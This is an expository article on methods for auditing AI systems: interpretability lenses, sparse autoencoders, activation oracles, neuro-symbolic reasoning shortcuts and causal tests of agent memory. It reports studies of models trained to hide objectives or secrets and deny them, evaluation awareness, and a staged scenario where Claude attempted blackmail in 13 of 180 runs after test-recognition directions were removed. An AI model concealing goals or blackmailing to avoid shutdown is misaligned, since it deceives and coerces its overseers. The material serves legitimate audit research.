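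To test whether the J-space has a special role in what the model reports, researchers asked Claude to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They derived a pattern for each item by a different method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two items put the swapped-in item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders did so in only 5%, although they contained about 93% of the variation. Even this small effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values.

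They then compared tasks that require the same information. One set required the language of a passage, which they changed from Spanish to French. The other required the length of a line of text, and they changed numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties. The table shows one example from each set.

| Task | Was the information in the word list? | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | yes | French, not Spanish |
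| Name a famous author in that language | yes | Victor Hugo, not García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | yes | still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | yes | still correct |
| State the length of a line | yes | 65 characters, not 46 |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes | S, not F |
| Continue a text with lines of that length | no | line breaks unchanged |

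The word "Spanish" was in the list when the model continued the passage, but changing it made no difference. A probe would have found the language there and could easily have misled an auditor about what produced the Spanish text. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, line length clearly affected where the model broke each line, but the list contained no number. An auditor who looked only at the list would have missed knowledge that the model was using.

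Both comparisons are small, with eight passages in the first and eleven in the second, and each has a limitation. The researchers changed Spanish to French only at the question's tokens, so the model could still get the language from the passage. They changed the numbers at every position, but there were hardly any numbers to change while the model was continuing the text.

A broader test supports the same division. The researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. With the widest range, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Claude's summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller, intact model.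 Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its steps.

These results support a distinction between two ways of using information more than one between facts the model can and can't report. Claude correctly gives a line's length when asked, but that answer comes through the J-space, and the line breaks apparently don't. A correct report therefore doesn't show what controlled the breaks.

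The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, some of its lists make no sense, and the researchers can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. Part of the link with reports also results from the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words.

Anthropic invited outside comments before publication. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, describes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The experiments with several languages worked, and swapping an item had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions,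 swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken intermediate word, so this test didn't establish that Qwen uses an intermediate step. Nanda is still convinced that language models have a working memory for intermediate results, and he considers the lens an approximate way to read it.

The study takes the name "global workspace" from a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic says the findings don't settle whether Claude feels anything. A comparison by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache is more relevant to an audit. They note that people often give fictitious explanations of their own mental processes, and they cite earlier work by the same Anthropic group in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did so.

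### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property it was trained to find. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite neural activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The directions are called features. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\left\lVert h - \Big(b + \sum_i f_i d_i\Big) \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (never negative), and $b$ is a constant list of numbers. The first term penalises errors in the rewritten version. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty.

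Suppose a layer has only two units, with activations 1.2 and 1.6, and the list contains the directions "red" (1, 0), "near" (0, 1) and "red block within reach" (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activations exactly with "red" at strength 1.2 and "near" at strength 1.6, for a total of 2.8, or with "red block within reach" alone at strength 2. The penalty favours the second description. But the rest of the network may well treat colour and distance separately, so a shorter description doesn't necessarily show how the network works.

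Someone also has to name each feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The list of features can be long and mostly irrelevant to an auditor. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of features aligned with the J-space, and the rest mostly concerned syntax and other low-level processing. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens does, but also many more unimportant ones.

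### Models that answer questions about neural activations

A newer method lets the auditor ask questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to take another model's neural activations as input. The prompt to the copy, called the oracle, contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the program adds the neural activations $v$ from the model under study:

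$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The fraction has the direction of $v$ but length 1, so multiplying it by the length of $h$ makes the added vector as long as $h$. The training data contained about a million examples. Some trained the oracle to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions or to classify a text, for example as positive or negative. Others trained it to predict the words before or after the passage that the activations came from. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

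An oracle's answers are easy to read and can express relations that a list of words can't, but the oracle may be doing the reasoning itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the neural activations and base its answer on that text. For example, if a customer wrote that a parcel was three weeks late, an oracle could recover the sentence and conclude that the customer was annoyed, even if the model under study had not. The paper proposes better training conversations, input from several layers and positions, and a stronger signal from the neural activations. According to the paper, these changes should only partly solve the problem.

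An oracle can also miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts because of fine-tuning. It distinguishes between a concept's presence in the activations and the oracle's ability to express it. An oracle is in effect a very powerful probe, so its answers are best treated as hypotheses to test by intervention.

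### Audits of planted knowledge

Researchers can test these methods by training a model to know something and conceal it, then asking an auditor to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, in the programs that scored its answers during training. The model also learned to hide this objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data.

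Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to this model. "Reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the task was to multiply two numbers. They never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. The older logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer, showed neither word. The difference is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

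In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of secret in language models. One type of model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed an instruction hidden in encoded text without revealing the instruction. The third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. For example, when they asked a model with a secret word to give hints about any word, it tended to choose the secret one. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for and given the output of one method at a time. It had one guess if the secret was a word or a gender, and five if it was an instruction.

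Methods that read neural activations, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, consistently helped the auditor, but the most effective methods needed no access to activations. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to hide the secret only in its own replies.

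Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on secrets of the same three kinds. The oracle identified the secret word in 21% of trials, against 4% for the best earlier method that used neural activations. For hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of this type scored 52%. On the gender test, the oracle also beat the best earlier method of this type, which used sparse autoencoders. On two of the three kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best method that had no access to neural activations.

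In another test, researchers trained models on bad advice, for example about money, and gave the oracle the difference between the models' activations before and after this training. The oracle identified the subject of the training about as well as an existing method that needed separate tuning for each task.

Even the improved figures leave an auditor with little evidence when a search finds nothing. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a secret word, and the method finds such words 21% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After one unsuccessful search, the chance is still

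$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.79}{0.5 \times 0.79 + 0.5} \approx 0.44$$

At a success rate of 59%, it would be about 0.29. More searches would reduce it further, but if the method keeps failing for the same reason, the reduction would be smaller than one calculated from these figures.

Research in 2026 has moved on to knowledge that is harder to express in one word. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to investigate whether a specially trained model represents its situation as a test or as real use. The researchers take neural activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. They ask each question with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the option listed last.

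### From planted knowledge to ordinary knowledge

Planted secrets may be easier to find than knowledge from ordinary training. Nanda warns that training a secret into a model tends to distort its internals, for example by making the planted subject active all the time. The word "reward" appearing during a multiplication could be a trace of this. Cywiński and colleagues tried to limit the distortion by adding unrelated examples to the training sets for the word and gender secrets, ten times as many as the original 300 and 500. This makes their test more realistic, but nobody knows whether it makes the secrets as hard to find as ordinary knowledge.

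The auditor in these tests also knows that there is a secret and what kind it is. In an ordinary model there may be nothing to find, so false alarms matter more. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to produce many false alarms, and recommends using it to suggest explanations that other methods can check.

Knowledge that a model has practised for a long time may also bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this could happen to a harmful behaviour if it became as automatic as breaking lines in the right place. A planted objective that the model learned recently may not have become that automatic.

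Some tests use knowledge from ordinary training, such as the fact that a spider has eight legs. The researchers knew the right answer because they chose the question. But only the tests with planted secrets involve concealment, so success on both kinds doesn't show how well a method would find something that a model had learned to conceal without anyone intending it.

In the closest case in the study by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant in a staged scenario and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model called the situation a test in 3% of runs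 and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

The researchers conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, though the model still declined to attempt blackmail in most runs, often on ethical grounds. Nanda thinks there is probably some real effect, but the intervention may only have kept the model from writing words such as "test", which would change everything it wrote afterwards. Nobody planted this knowledge in the model, so there is no known answer against which to check the two explanations. One way to distinguish them would be to block the written words without intervening on the activations, and see whether the model still attempts blackmail.

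## Whether a symbol means what its label says

Researchers who find a feature in a trained network have to work out a name for it, but the designers of many hybrid systems, known as neuro-symbolic systems, choose the names before training. For a self-driving car, they might choose "pedestrian" and "red light", write rules that turn these symbols into actions, and train a network to decide from the camera image which symbols apply. If the names are accurate, an auditor can read what the network has recognised without training a probe.

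### The auditable-by-design argument

*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that neuro-symbolic systems are inherently auditable because their rules are part of the computation, unlike rules extracted from a network after training. A log of the reasoning steps should therefore let an auditor reconstruct which rules led to a decision. An engineer can also correct a fault by editing a rule instead of retraining the network.

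The argument depends on three premises:

1. An auditor can read the symbols.
2. The symbols mean what their labels say.
3. Nothing else determines the output.

If all three are true, reading the symbols shows why the system acted. The first is true of most neuro-symbolic systems.

The second premise is about grounding, the link between a symbol and what it is meant to stand for. Mättas, Järv and Tammet warn in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* that the word now also has a looser sense. Developers of language-model software call an answer grounded if it draws on retrieved documents or cites a source, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct or that its words are linked to the right things.

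*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) describes a common reason for believing the second premise. People expect to understand the network's symbols because those symbols have to comply with the rules.

### McDermott's warning

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that programmers gave a procedure a name such as "UNDERSTAND" and then treated the name as evidence of what the procedure did. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He proposed naming the procedure "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

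Renaming the symbol "close-enough-for-pickup" to "q17" would not change what the gripper robot does, but a reader would have no reason to think from the new name that the symbol is about distance. If a handwritten rule creates the symbol, the reader can look up the rule's conditions, but if a network creates it, the reader has to compare the symbol with measured distances in many pictures.

Developers often have no data for this comparison. Labelling every pedestrian and traffic light in a set of pictures is expensive, so they usually train the network only on the correct final answers, such as "stop" or "go". The programmer uses the names to write the rules, but they have no effect on what the network learns.

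### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network trained this way can learn a reasoning shortcut, getting the right answers from the wrong symbols. For example, suppose the gripper robot sees two cards, each showing 0 or 1, and has to lift a block if exactly one card shows 1 (the exclusive-or function). The network reads the cards, and a fixed rule compares the two readings. In training, the only feedback is whether the robot should have lifted the block. The table shows what happens if the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

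| Cards | Network's symbols | Should the robot lift? | Does it lift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no | no |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no | no |

Every action is right even though every symbol is false. More training won't help, because the network already has a perfect score on these four cases, which are the only possible ones. The error appears when someone uses the symbols for something else. If a new rule tells the robot to lift the block only when both cards show 1, the robot will lift it when both show 0.

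*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with more dangerous consequences. A car must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Its network could label both "red light" and never use the label "pedestrian", and the car would still stop every time it should. If engineers then put the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that it may proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road.

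The car's explanations would also be wrong. If it stopped for a pedestrian, the reason recorded in its log would be a red light. Guo and colleagues require an explanation to reflect the computation that the system performed. This explanation meets that requirement, because the decision did go through the symbol "red light". An engineer could also prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but the proof would be worthless if the network never turned that symbol on.

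### Counting the possible shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define reasoning shortcuts formally and show how to count them. Let $g$ be the true values in a situation, such as the numbers on the two cards. The network turns them into symbols $\alpha(g)$, and the rules turn symbols into an answer, $\beta$. The network has learned a shortcut if

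$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data, but } \alpha(g) \neq g \text{ for some } g$$

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings $\alpha$ that satisfy the first condition, minus one for the correct mapping.

For the cards, the answer is "same" for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a network that sees both cards at once can report each of these pairs correctly or as the other. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities, and there are another 4 for the two pairs that differ. Together they combine into 4 × 4 = 16 mappings that always give the right action, of which 15 are shortcuts. If one network reads each card separately, its report of one card can't depend on the other. Only two mappings then work, the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1 on both cards.

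The number of mappings that always give the right answer grows quickly when many situations have the same answer. In a version of the driving task with symbols for green lights, red lights and pedestrians, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop". If the training data include all eight, there are $7^7$ = 823,543 such mappings, and only one gives the symbols their intended meanings.

This count covers only networks that give definite symbols, and it assumes that the pictures determine the true values and that those values determine the answer. It also doesn't show how likely training is to produce a shortcut. But for many systems that reason with probabilities, including DeepProbLog, a count of zero guarantees, under the same assumptions, that a network that gives perfect answers on the training distribution has learned the right symbols.

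### How often networks learn them

Experiments by Marconato and colleagues compared three types of neuro-symbolic system. DeepProbLog uses a network to give each symbol a probability, then uses logical rules to calculate the probability of each answer. Logic Tensor Networks use rules with degrees of truth. Semantic Loss trains a network to produce both symbols and answers, and penalizes it if they don't fit the rules.

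The first test used three-card exclusive-or and the addition of two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of values. The researchers trained 30 nearly perfect models of each type for each task and checked their symbols. All the exclusive-or models and between 83% and 100% of the addition models had learned shortcuts. None of the models learned shortcuts when the networks had to process each input separately. This fits the theory if the same network reads all the cards, because reversing three cards changes the answer, but reversing two does not.

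Separate processing was not enough when the training data were incomplete. In another addition task, only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits appeared in training, and the digits in each pair were either both even or both odd. A network could therefore confuse even and odd digits without getting a sum wrong. For example, 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12, so it could read a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7.

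The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no symbols and four possible actions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

| Task | System | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding even or odd digits | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
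| Adding even or odd digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog with labels for the symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Guessing digits at random would give a symbol score of about 10. Scores near zero suggest that the networks could tell the digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong names. In the driving task, the symbol score was much higher but still poor. The answers were better without symbol labels than with them, so a developer who chose between the two systems by their actions alone would choose the one with the worse symbols.

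Researchers have since found shortcuts in agents that learn from reward. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe an agent that had to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. The agent could swap the symbols for the two objects without losing any reward, but the swap could cause errors if it used the symbols in a new task. They also describe language models that write both the symbols and the program for a task, and reach accurate answers with symbols that don't match the input.

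Engineers can now check a task for possible shortcuts before they train anything. A 2024 collection of test tasks called rsbench includes a program that estimates the number of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the rules and training examples as clues in a logic puzzle. If the puzzle has more than one solution, a shortcut is possible. In its example, a network learns four digits from addition problems and can swap 1 and 2 without contradicting any clue. Checking only for such swaps isn't enough, because a task that allows none can still have other shortcuts.

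### When the output depends on more than the symbols

The third premise can be false even when the symbols are correct. Networks usually give each symbol a score between 0 and 1, and the exact score can carry information beyond the label's meaning, which is called concept leakage.

Suppose the gripper robot has to lift small blocks and leave large ones, but its only symbols are "red" and "blue". Training also sets the system's last step, which makes the robot lift a block if the two symbols' scores add up to more than 1.

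| Block | Red | Blue | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small red | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | lift |
| Large red | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 | leave |
| Small blue | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | lift |
| Large blue | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | leave |

If an auditor rounds the scores, the colour is right for every block, so the symbols pass any test of accuracy. But the robot acts on size, which has no symbol. An auditor who saw "red" beside "lift" could easily conclude that the robot lifts blocks because they are red.

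*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed that trained networks encode information in their scores beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies don't fully prevent this leakage. One test for leakage is to round the scores to 0 or 1 and rerun the system. In the robot example, rounding makes every sum exactly 1, so the robot lifts nothing.

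Results can get worse after rounding even without leakage, because some scores reflect real uncertainty. If the network gives "hand in the way" a score of 0.4, the robot should be careful, and rounding the score to 0 would remove the warning.

Some designs let the output bypass the symbols. With Semantic Loss, the network produces the answer directly and doesn't use the rules after training, so the symbols are a second output beside the answer. This may be why adding remedies on the digit task never raised Semantic Loss's symbol score above 61.5, although its answers always scored at least 99.3.

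The driving study also tested a model from other researchers that learns unnamed concepts along with the 21 named ones and uses both to choose an action. It scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on symbols, better on both than DeepProbLog with labels. But the 21 named symbols show only part of what determined the action.

If a system learns its rules as well as its symbols, the rules can be misleading too. Suppose the network reads only the first card the wrong way round. The system can then learn the rule "lift if the symbols are the same" and still act correctly every time. An auditor who reads this rule will believe the robot does the opposite of what it actually does. Labels for the symbols help less here, because a system can learn accurate symbols and still not recover the intended rules.

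### Remedies and their costs

The remedies address different problems, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | Ties symbols to cases that people have checked | Annotation | Errors in combinations without labels |
| Several tasks with the same symbols | Rules out symbols that fail any of the tasks | Correct answers for every task | Wrong symbols that pass all the tasks |
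| Hard values instead of scores | Stops leakage through the exact score | Loses real uncertainty | The symbols can still be wrong |
| An ensemble of networks | Flags ambiguous symbols | Training several networks | All the networks can make the same mistake |

Labels are the most direct remedy, but ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of symbols. With 21 yes-or-no symbols, there are more than two million combinations. In the task with even and odd digits, labels alone left the symbol scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks near zero. Adding a penalty that encouraged the networks to use all the digits raised the scores to 88.0 and 98.6, respectively. Large pretrained models can supply labels more cheaply, but they sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

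Training networks on more than one task improved their symbol scores in one experiment. Networks that learned only to add digits scored about zero, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored at least 98.

The choice of tasks matters, though. Suppose the only training examples are the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), and the network must give the sum and product of each. A network that swaps the values of 4 and 5, and of 2 and 3, still gets every answer right, because the order of the digits doesn't affect either result. These two tasks therefore don't rule out every incorrect reading of the digits, although the overview states that they do. Also asking whether the first digit is larger would rule out this swap, as would adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8. The network can get 5 + 5 right only if it reads 5 correctly, and the other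 sums then determine the remaining digits.

An ensemble can show an auditor which symbols to distrust, though it doesn't correct them. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to reach the right answers using different symbols. If one network reads the two cards correctly and another reverses them, their average score for each card is 0.5, which marks the symbols as ambiguous. If all the networks agree on "green light", that symbol is more likely to be right. Developers can then ask people to label only the ambiguous symbols.

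A single network that scores each card independently can't express this ambiguity properly. For the cards (1, 0), it would have to give each card a score of 0.5, which gives the combination (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 even though it leads to the wrong action. NeSyDM, a method from 2026, avoids this with one network that can represent how symbols depend on one another. In experiments, it matched or outperformed bears at estimating its uncertainty and at identifying symbols correctly in unfamiliar situations.

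According to a comparison in the August 2026 revision of the overview, researchers have tested four remedies on realistic driving scenes, including labels for the symbols, and none prevented all the shortcuts.

### What remains of the argument

Some of the advantages that Guo and colleagues claim don't depend on the labels. In a system such as DeepProbLog, answers follow the rules applied to the network's symbols, whatever those symbols mean. Shortcuts do no harm if people need only correct answers in familiar situations and never use the symbols for anything else.

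Reading the symbols only partly explains an action. If fixed rules calculate the output from hard symbols alone, the log accurately describes that calculation, but only if the symbols have McDermott's arbitrary names instead of meaningful labels. An auditor can say that the car stopped because G0034 was on. To say that it stopped because of a red light, the auditor also needs evidence that G0034 responds to red lights and not to something else that requires the car to stop.

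Labelled test pictures can provide this evidence, and checking a trained network takes far fewer labels than training one. The most useful pictures show situations in which the possible meanings differ, such as a pedestrian crossing at a green light, or an empty street with a red light. If G0034 turns on for both, "red light" is the wrong label. If it turns on only for the red light, the auditor can use the label for similar scenes, but would have to test it again before relying on it at night or in a country where traffic lights look different.

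## Which memory a language-model agent acted on

Language-model agents usually keep their records as ordinary sentences, so an auditor can read them directly. If the gripper robot's memory store contains the note "The new arm reaches 6 inches", a technician can check the note by measuring the arm. It is harder to tell whether the robot acted on the note, because the model could have answered from its weights or from another line in the prompt.

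### Weights, context and memory store

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write an agent's choice of action at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \text{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $I$ for its standing instructions, $o_t$ for what it currently observes, and $M$ for the whole memory store. The search returns a few entries from the store, $m_t$, and the program puts them in the prompt. The model's context consists of $I$, $o_t$ and $m_t$.

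An engineer can do different things with knowledge in each of these places.

| Place | What an engineer can read | How to correct it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No separate entries, only answers and indirect evidence such as probes | Retrain or edit the weights, with possible side effects | No known method removes one fact cleanly |
| Context | The exact prompt, if the program saved it | Change the text before the next call | Leave the text out of the next prompt |
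| Memory store | Each entry | Rewrite the entry | Delete the entry, though copies may remain |

*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates stores outside the model best for supporting provenance, permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model worst. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which compares research on memory in brains and language models, finds that no system can yet delete one complete memory without changing related knowledge. According to the paper, the advantage of language models over brains is that researchers can change a chosen part and run the system again under the same conditions.

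Even a readable store can be hard to search. Many agents convert each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and retrieve the entries most similar to the current request. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the log may not resemble the question. An agent may also fail to use an entry it retrieves, because models recall information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from its beginning or end.

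### Kinds of memory that differ only by a tag

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents have borrowed the memory types of Soar and ACT-R without the boundaries between those types. The older architectures enforced the difference between a rule and a fact. In a language-model agent, a skill, a fact and an episode are often the same kind of text entry, distinguished only by a tag. Nothing in the running system stops a lesson from overwriting a fact, or an expired permission from allowing an action.

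Suppose the robot's store contains the episode "On Monday the gripper closed at 8 inches." If a summarising program drops "On Monday" and files the rest under skills, it turns a record of one event into an instruction that nobody gave the robot. The label "skills" reaches the model as another word in the prompt, if at all.

The contrast with Soar is weaker than the survey suggests, because a Soar rule learned from a recalled fact can keep the old value after someone corrects the fact. But Soar still determines how each kind of memory takes effect. A recalled fact does nothing until a rule tests it, whereas any text that reaches a language model can work as an instruction, whatever its tag.

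Ding and colleagues want each entry to record who authorised it, where it applies and where it came from, with stricter requirements for entries that the agent can execute. Of the 435 works they classified, only 72 dealt with authority, and 160 with how entries change. Such a record protects the robot only if ordinary program code enforces it, for example by blocking a skill whose permission has expired. If the record is only more text in the prompt, the model can still act against it.

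### What a retrieval log leaves open

A retrieval log lists the entries that the search returned at each step. It can be used to rule entries out, since an entry that never reached the prompt can't have affected the answer directly. But it doesn't establish that the model used the entries it lists, because the model may have been able to answer without them or may have missed them in a long prompt.

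Collecting more logs doesn't necessarily help. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, studies a related question, which is how much each entry contributes to an agent's success over many tasks. In the simplest version, the expected success on a task is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \beta + \sum_{i \in S} \varphi_i$$

where $\beta$ is the success rate without any entries, $S$ is the set of entries retrieved, and $\varphi_i$ is the value of entry $i$.

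Suppose an agent has four notes and always retrieves two. It succeeds 60% of the time when it retrieves note 1 and 40% of the time otherwise. The table shows two explanations that fit these results perfectly.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without notes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Value of note 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Value of each other note | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Success with note 1 and another note | 0.6 | 0.6 |
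| Success with two other notes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Success with note 2 alone | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Notes 2, 3 and 4 help the agent in A but harm it in B. We can tell from the log that note 1 is worth 0.2 more than each of the others, but we can distinguish the two explanations only with a task that has a different number of notes.

Behnam proves that if an agent always retrieves the same number of entries, no log of any length determines the value of any entry. The logs determined no values in any of 55 configurations across fourteen standard benchmarks. Behnam's remedy varies the number of entries and sometimes retrieves relevant ones that the agent has rarely used. On one collection of questions, this raised the share of entries with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%, and accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. Even a well-determined value is an average over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether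 the agent used the entry in a particular answer.

### Removing an entry and replacing it

To find out about a particular answer, an auditor can change the entry and run the agent again. Debrief did this with the factors behind a simulated pilot's decision, and researchers do it with neural activations, but a text entry is much easier to edit. The test has four steps:

1. Save the full prompt, the model version and the settings, and rerun the agent several times without changes to see how often its answer varies by itself.
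2. Remove the entry and rerun.
3. Put a false entry of the same form and length in its place and rerun.
4. Compare the answers.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide which memories to give an agent, comparing results without a memory, with it, and with an altered version of it.

An auditor can edit either the memory store or the saved prompt, and the choice affects what is tested. If the auditor deletes a note from the store, the search may replace it with the next most similar note, so two things change at once. Editing the saved prompt avoids this and tests only how the model uses the text. An engineer who plans to delete a note permanently needs to test the search as well, which requires editing the store.

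Suppose an auditor tests 100 answers, each given with one relevant note in the prompt. When the auditor removes the note, 70 answers stay the same. When the auditor replaces it with a false one, 55 answers change.

The 30 answers that changed when the auditor removed the note depended on it, except for any that changed by chance. If 5 of the 100 answers also change when the auditor reruns the agent without edits, about 5 of the 30 changes may be due to chance.

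In the 70 cases where removing a note left the answer unchanged, the model may still have used the note when it was present and produced the same answer from its weights or another entry when it was not. An auditor who ran only the removal test could therefore greatly underestimate how much the agent relies on its store.

The 55 answers that changed after the note was replaced show that its content could affect the answer. As with changes to neural activations, the evidence is strongest when the new answer is the one the auditor predicted, for example when the robot now gives its arm's reach as 9 inches, the figure in the false note. The 45 unchanged answers are evidence that the note's content didn't control them, but the model may also have rejected a false note as implausible where it would have accepted the true one.

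The two totals don't show how many answers changed in both tests. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 30, so the auditor has to compare the results question by question. Here is one possible result.

| After removal | After replacement | Answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 27 | The answer depended on the note, and nothing else supplied it |
| Same | Changed | 28 | The note could affect the answer, but the model had another source for it |
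| Changed | Same | 3 | Having a note mattered more than what it said, or the change was chance |
| Same | Same | 42 | No sign that the note mattered |

Removing one item at a time can miss duplicates, as it could with Debrief. To avoid this, *MemCredit* (2026) measures an entry's effect with different sets of other entries present:

$$\Delta_i(S) = V(S \cup \{m_i\}) - V(S)$$

where $V$ is how well the agent does with a given set and $m_i$ is the entry being tested. If two notes give the arm's reach, the difference is zero when $S$ contains the other note and may be large when it doesn't. Duplicates complicate replacement too, because a false note beside a true copy gives the model a contradiction to resolve.

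### Results on real agents

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) provides a clear positive result. Its agents wrote memory files while they explored a world of blocks for 30 hours, and most discovered that they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, so that no duplicates remained. The agent's average then fell from six towers to two, which is how many it could build with the blocks the world started with. Its scores on three other goals stayed the same, so the edit is unlikely to have damaged its memory in general. The comparison covers five runs per goal.

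In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent designs by removing or changing what the agents had in memory. The tests covered nine environments, including web shopping and household tasks. The agents' memory held complete logs of earlier successes and short lessons drawn from such logs. The researchers emptied the logs, shuffled their steps, or swapped in logs from unrelated tasks. They also corrupted the lessons or replaced them with strings of meaningless characters.

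On most tasks, damaging the raw records greatly reduced success, but damaging the lessons made almost no difference. One of the four designs stored only lessons. Removing them reduced its success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupted, irrelevant and even meaningless lessons worked about as well as the real ones. Apparently the agent benefited from having some text in that position, as in the third row of the table above. A removal test alone would have suggested that the agent was using the lessons' content.

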